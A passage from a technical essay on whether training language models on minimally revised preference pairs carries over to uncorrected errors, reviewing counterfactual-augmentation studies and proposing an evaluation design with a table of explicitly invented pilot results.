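| Rewritten $y_3$ over $y_0$ | 0 | 3 | Many |

If the quality of the winner is the main cause, $y_3$ over $y_2$ should do clearly better than $y_1$ over $y_0$, and about as well as $y_3$ over $y_0$. If the gap is the main cause, $y_3$ over $y_0$ should beat both one-correction datasets, and those two should do equally well. If clean contrast matters most, the rewritten winners should do much worse than the unedited $y_3$ against the same losers.

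In the first comparison, the pairs $y_1$ over $y_0$ and $y_3$ over $y_2$ each differ by one correction, so the log-linear formula predicts about the same update from each on average. If training on $y_3$ over $y_2$ gave clearly better results, that would mean winner quality matters through something the formula leaves out.

A pair with three corrections provides three times as many corrections to learn from as a pair with one, so the comparison should also include one-correction datasets with three times as many answers. Also, $y_2$ already contains two corrections, so it is slightly less like the model's own text than $y_0$. Recording the probability of each inserted word, as for any revised pair, would show whether that matters.

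The objective has to vary too, because CLAIR clearly beat sampled pairs only with APO-zero. Four datasets, two objectives and three random seeds make 24 runs. SFT on $y_1$ and on $y_3$, with three seeds each, adds 6 more and measures what the model learns from the preferred answers alone. The larger one-correction datasets add another 12. By the earlier estimate, detecting a difference of 3 points reliably would take about 2,200 test questions.

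## Whether lessons from small edits carry over to unedited cases

A reviser corrects the errors in one set of answers, but the trained model can make mistakes that nobody corrected when it answers other prompts. Most of the evidence on whether corrections carry over to such cases comes from text classification, where researchers have trained models on minimally edited examples since 2019.

Kaushik and colleagues took 2,440 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative, and gave each to two online workers to edit. The workers had to make the opposite label true, keep the review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One edit raised a rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. A revision took roughly five minutes.

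Kaushik and colleagues then trained classifiers on the original reviews, the edited ones, or both. The table shows the percentage of test reviews classified correctly by a support vector machine, which weighs individual words, and by BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text.

| Training reviews | Word-based: originals | Word-based: edited | BERT: originals | BERT: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
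| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

The word-based classifier trained on originals did no better than guessing on edited reviews. It had learned that "romantic" signals a positive review and "horror" a negative one. Someone who turns a negative review of a horror film into a positive one leaves the word "horror" in place, so when originals and edits are combined, the word appears under both labels and no longer predicts either. Compared with training on the same number of originals, training on the combined data lowered each classifier's score on ordinary reviews by less than two points.

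The gains on edited reviews probably overstate the method's benefit, because the same pool of workers wrote the edits for training and testing. Text from other sources is a fairer test. Kaushik and colleagues tested five kinds of classifier on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews. Classifiers trained on a mix of original and edited reviews beat those trained on an equal number of originals in 14 of the 15 comparisons. BERT gained 5.1 points on Amazon, 3.6 on Twitter and 4.1 on Yelp.

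They ran a similar experiment on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary sentence pairs scored 90.4 percent on ordinary test pairs but 54.3 percent on test pairs whose first sentence people had edited to change the label. Training on 8,300 pairs that included edits gave 64.6 percent on the edited test pairs, against 44.6 percent for 8,300 ordinary pairs. Including edits lowered accuracy on ordinary test pairs by 4.3 points, a larger drop than in the earlier experiment.

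Editors rewrote positive reviews as negative and negative reviews as positive, so their habits appeared under both labels. In revised preference pairs, the reviser's habits appear only in the preferred answer, so the success of edited reviews doesn't guarantee that revised pairs will bring the same benefit.

### Why an edit can hide what it leaves alone

Later results were mixed. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) explain why with a small mathematical model. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and two groups of features. The robust features $x_r$ really determine the label, and the spurious features $x_s$ only happen to accompany it in the training data:

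$$x_r = y\,\mu_r + \text{noise}, \qquad x_s = y\,\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

Suppose the noise has variance one and $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length one. A linear classifier fitted by least squares goes through the following stages.

1. **Original data only.** The two groups look equally useful, so the classifier gives them equal weight. Its weights are $(\mu_r/3,\ \mu_s/3)$.
2. **Complete edits.** The editor moves the robust features to where the opposite label would put them, by adding $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious ones alone. Every spurious value now appears once with each label. The weights become $(\mu_r/2,\ 0)$, which is the ideal solution.
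3. **Incomplete edits.** Split the robust features into $x_{r1}$ and $x_{r2}$, and suppose that editors only ever change $x_{r1}$. Then $x_{r2}$ also appears with both labels, exactly as the spurious features do, and its weight drops to zero too.

In the third case, the classifier has learned to ignore information needed for accurate classification. Let $a = \lVert\mu_{r1}\rVert^2$ be the share of the robust signal that the editors changed. If the spurious features become pure noise at test time, the accuracy is $\Phi(\sqrt{a})$ with incomplete edits and $\Phi(\sqrt{1/2})$ with no edits, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.

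| Training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 76% |
| Edits that change all of the robust signal | 84% |
| Edits that change 80 percent of it | 81% |
| Edits that change 25 percent of it | 69% |

In this model, edits are worse than no edits if they cover less than half of the signal. Joshi and He prove a similar result for a different measure of error, the average squared distance from the ideal classifier's output, with a threshold of about 0.767. By that measure, the weights above give an error of $1/6$ for the originals and $(1-a)/(2(1+a))$ for incomplete edits. The two are equal at $a = 1/2$, so the published threshold seems too high. Narrow edits do harm under both calculations.

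Preference training should suffer less from this problem. In the log-linear model of DPO, a feature that the reviser never touches keeps its starting weight rather than falling to zero. The trained model will therefore probably keep its old faults in areas the reviser ignored. This is an inference from a simplified model, though, and in a real network a change made for one reason can also affect unrelated behaviour.

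### Training on one kind of edit and testing on another

To test the idea, Joshi and He sorted the edits to the inference data into types, such as inserting words or changing a negation. They trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on 700 original examples and 700 edits of a single type. The baseline was trained on 1,400 original examples. Each column of the table shows accuracy on one type of edit, averaged over five runs.

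| Training data | A few words replaced | Words inserted | Negation changed | Quantity changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 | 74.4 |
| Edits replacing a few words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 | 69.9 |
| Edits inserting words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 | 66.3 |
| Edits replacing short phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 | 71.3 |

Models did well on the type of edit they had trained on, but often did worse than the baseline on other types. Training on insertions lowered scores on negations by 14 points. Phrase replacement carried over best, probably because it is a broad category that includes many single-word changes.

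Results were more encouraging on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where edits that replaced a few words raised accuracy on all four of the other types tested. Edits made up only 683 of the 9,427 training examples, because a model trained on edits alone had done no better than guessing. The ordinary examples may have supplied signals that the edits left out.

With the inference training set held at 1,400 examples, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI, a test set that covers more kinds of writing than the training data. Adding more edits of the same mixture helped less. Edited data beat ordinary data on MNLI only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. For BoolQ, more edits reduced accuracy on a different set of questions.

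The edits also helped less when the starting model was better. On MNLI, they barely changed BERT's accuracy, from 59.7 to 60.2 percent, and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8 to 70.0. Current language models start with far more knowledge than either, so they may have less to gain from edits that only cancel a simple word association.

The edits even made negation words a more reliable sign of contradiction, because editors often created contradictions by inserting "not" or "no". On test examples where a negation word did not mean contradiction, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 55.7 percent. Similarly, a reviser that fixes many overconfident claims by adding "may" could teach a model to hedge when the facts are certain.

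### Giving up strict minimality

Larger edits might help if narrow ones are the problem. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried larger edits in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. They tuned GPT-2, an older language model, on film reviews of a single sentiment, then had it write a new sentence with the opposite sentiment to the original. The new sentence had to contain the original's main concepts, such as "movie" or "plot devices", but could otherwise differ. The version shown below also kept as much of the original's opening as was neutral in sentiment.

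Each row of the table adds 2,203 examples from one source while keeping the training set the same size. The figures are RoBERTa's accuracies, averaged over 30 runs.

| Added examples | Edit distance | Ordinary film reviews | Human-edited film reviews | Twitter | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.2 | 92.1 | 77.9 | 94.7 | 90.4 |
| Automatic word swaps | 13 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 77.6 | 94.2 | 91.0 |
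| Looser rewrites | 48 | 92.9 | 94.8 | 78.7 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
| Minimal edits by people | 20 | 93.1 | 96.1 | 80.3 | 94.5 | 91.9 |

The looser rewrites beat automatic word swaps on every test in the table, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Minimal edits made by people did better than the looser rewrites on Twitter and on edited reviews, and no worse on Amazon. The looser method therefore mainly improved on bad minimal edits.

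The source of the improvement isn't clear. When Howard and colleagues checked 50 of the looser rewrites by hand, only about half had changed the sentiment. Training on the looser rewrites still helped despite the many wrong labels, which suggests that some of the gain came from more varied language. They also found that rewrites that stayed closer to the original did better on Twitter, Amazon and edited reviews than ones that strayed further, and about the same elsewhere, but most of the gaps were under one point. Rewrites with no required concepts did worse.

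CLAIR's pairs differ in more than half of their combined tokens, so they are closer to these rewrites than to a one-word correction. Their extra variety could help on new prompts, even though it makes the contrast within each pair less clear. This is a guess based on single sentences from film reviews.

### Editing one quality of an answer at a time

Srivastava and colleagues experimented with edited examples in reward models, a setting closer to preference training. They started from UltraFeedback pairs and used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five qualities that matter for each question, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. The same model then improved a rejected answer or worsened a preferred answer on a single quality. Edited answers therefore appear on both the winning and the losing side, unlike in revised pairs.

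One kind of tie attaches an unrelated question to two existing answers. Another is made by rewriting a rejected answer so that its content matches the preferred one but its style stays the same. Both kinds beat the targeted edits alone. The unrelated questions did best on RewardBench, a general test of whether reward models choose the better answer. The rewrites did best on reWordBench, which repeats RewardBench after changes such as paraphrasing or extra punctuation.

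The table gives the accuracy of reward models that are built on Gemma-2-9B and compare two answers directly. RRM is an earlier method that adds training pairs that include answers to other questions.

| Training data | UltraFeedback, held out | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6 | 81.2 | 60.0 |
| Original pairs and RRM's additions | 75.2 | 82.5 | 64.7 |
| Original pairs, targeted edits and ties | 74.0 | 87.8 | 72.7 |

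As with the film reviews, the edits slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data and raised it elsewhere. Most of the RewardBench gain came from safety, where accuracy rose from 77.5 to 87.1 percent, and reasoning, where it rose from 85.9 to 94.4 percent. Accuracy on ordinary chat didn't improve. When the weaker Gemma-3-27B made the edits, accuracy was 85.2 percent on RewardBench and 67.9 percent on reWordBench, so some of the benefit depends on the editor's ability.

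When an edit-trained reward model and an ordinary one each picked the best of 32 answers from Gemma-2-9B, GPT-4 preferred the edit-trained model's pick 44.8 percent of the time and the ordinary model's pick 21.9 percent; the rest were ties. Srivastava and colleagues used the edited pairs to train reward models, which judge answers, but not a language model that writes them, so applying the result to DPO is still an inference. They also leave open whether their method protects against spurious patterns very different from those in the added data.

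Stating the reason for each preference can also show a model which difference matters. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If the preferred box is always large and red and the rejected one is always small and blue, the reward model may learn to prefer red. Their method converts a short reason, such as "it picks up the large box", into a direction in the model's internal representation and makes the preference depend on that direction.

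A robotics study reported up to 1.5 times the reward accuracy of earlier methods when circumstances changed, and up to twice the performance on new tasks. Robot movements are a distant analogy for text, but a CLAIR-style reviser already writes out its reasons for each correction, and DPO doesn't use them.

### Where revised pairs may fail to transfer

A model trained on small edits may not learn to avoid faults that the reviser never fixes. Joshi and He have shown this failure in classifiers, but extending it to revised pairs is an inference. A reviser that is good at dates but poor at spotting faulty logic will produce thousands of pairs about dates and few about logic. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar weakness in all fixed preference data, which teaches only the differences that the collected comparisons contain. Faults that appear only when the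 model continues from its own earlier mistakes may be missing from the pairs. A builder can count the corrections by type and compare them with the faults in a fresh sample of the model's answers. If 40 percent of the faults are logical and only 5 percent of the corrections are, the dataset has a gap that more pairs from the same reviser won't fill.

**Subjects outside the prompts.** Training on edited film reviews helped with product reviews and tweets, but those tasks still required the same judgment. Language models are used for much more varied tasks, and gains on one benchmark can accompany losses on another, as with CLAIR's drop on MMLU. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an openly documented family of language models, found that the best amount of preference data depends on the task. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs and then levelled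 off or fell, while other tasks peaked at different points. Those pairs were not revisions, so applying the finding to edited answers is also an inference, but it is a good reason to measure each subject separately.

When Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA on human corrections of Muffin's answers, LLaVA improved by much less than Muffin had, probably because it doesn't make all of Muffin's mistakes. If it shares a quarter of them, only about 5,000 of 20,000 revised pairs correct errors it would make. The other 15,000 mostly train it against text it was already unlikely to write.

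Experiments with ordinary preference pairs have given conflicting results on how much it matters whether the answers come from the model itself. *CroCo* (2026) trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, on pairs generated by the smaller aya-3B. Gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero or slightly negative, whereas pairs from EuroLLM's own outputs helped in 10 of 14 settings. In *SIMPLEMIX* (2025), DPO on the model's own answers and DPO on other models' answers scored within a point of each other on every measure for UltraFeedback and another public dataset, and a balanced mixture did best.

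The training objective may matter as well. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained small Llama and Gemma models on mathematics pairs generated by Qwen models. Its own loss did better than DPO and doesn't need the probabilities that the Qwen models assigned to their answers.

Revised pairs are probably more sensitive to which model wrote the original answers than these results suggest, since a correction is useful only if the model being trained makes the error. The builder can avoid this problem by generating new answers from the second model and revising those. If that costs too much, the builder can compute the probability the second model assigns to the removed words and drop the pairs where it is very low.

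We can only infer whether lessons from small edits carry over to long answers that need a different structure, partly because the classification experiments avoided long texts. Kaushik and colleagues removed the longest fifth of the reviews to make editing manageable, and Howard and colleagues worked with single sentences because their method was too slow on whole reviews. Even among the reviews that Kaushik and colleagues kept, workers edited longer ones less consistently. The positions that two workers changed in the same review overlapped by 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 tokens and by 16.2 percent for those over 300.

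Suppose a user asks which of two job offers to take, and the model writes 800 words describing each offer without ever comparing them. A minimal edit can correct a salary figure, but both answers in the pair then have the same poor structure, so training on that pair with DPO doesn't teach the model a better one. Ranking several independently written answers teaches structure better, because some of them are likely to be organised differently.

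### A test set with three parts

A builder can check for most of these failures with prompts set aside before training. The test set needs edited cases, unedited cases and a new subject.

The edited cases are held-out pairs from the same reviser. The useful measure is the share of pairs in which the revision has a higher implicit reward than the original. A high share shows that the model has learned the kind of difference in the dataset, but not whether that difference is correctness or the reviser's style.

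To test whether a model has learned to prefer correct answers or the reviser's style, the builder can add some reversed pairs. The target model answers a question correctly, and the reviser inserts an error while otherwise writing as it usually does, so its wording appears in the worse answer. If the trained model prefers the corrupted answer, it has learned to prefer the reviser's style. This resembles Joshi and He's test in which a negation word no longer indicated contradiction.

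The unedited cases are new prompts of the same kind as those in the training data. The starting model and the trained model both answer them, and a judge who doesn't know which model wrote which answer records every fault and its type. The builder repeats the test on a subject the training data didn't cover, such as medicine if the pairs came from history and geography.

A pilot run can help test whether training also reduces faults that the reviser never fixes. The builder leaves out every pair that corrects one type of fault, such as wrong numbers, and checks whether the trained model still makes fewer of those mistakes. The control is a model trained on the same number of sampled pairs. Without it, the builder can't tell whether poor transfer comes from minimal revision or from preference training in general.

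The table shows invented results for the pilot, with 470 prompts in each set of new answers.

| Test | Starting model | Revised pairs | Sampled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited cases: revision has the higher implicit reward | – | 94% | 71% |
| Reversed pairs: correct answer has the higher implicit reward | – | 58% | 66% |
| Unedited cases: answers with a fault of a corrected type | 30% | 20% | 25% |
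| Unedited cases: answers with a wrong number (left out of the pairs) | 12% | 12% | 9% |
| New subject: answers with a fault of a corrected type | 34% | 31% | 28% |

Training on the revised pairs reduced the faults they covered, but the model's 94 percent score on edited cases overstates what it learned. It scored 58 percent on reversed pairs, which is not far above chance, so much of its preference comes from the reviser's wording. There is no sign that the improvement carries over to wrong numbers.

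The smaller gaps are uncertain. If the two models answered separate sets of 470 prompts, the test would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the fault rate from 30 to 22 percent. Using the same prompts for both models makes it somewhat more sensitive. The three-point gain on the new subject and the gap there between the two kinds of training are each about one standard error.

With these results, the builder should first rewrite the reviser's instructions to remove the habits that the reversed pairs exposed, and add corrections of numbers. If the new subject still doesn't improve, the builder should revise the model's own answers to prompts from that subject. Mixing in some sampled pairs may also help, as ordinary examples seem to have done for the yes-or-no questions.
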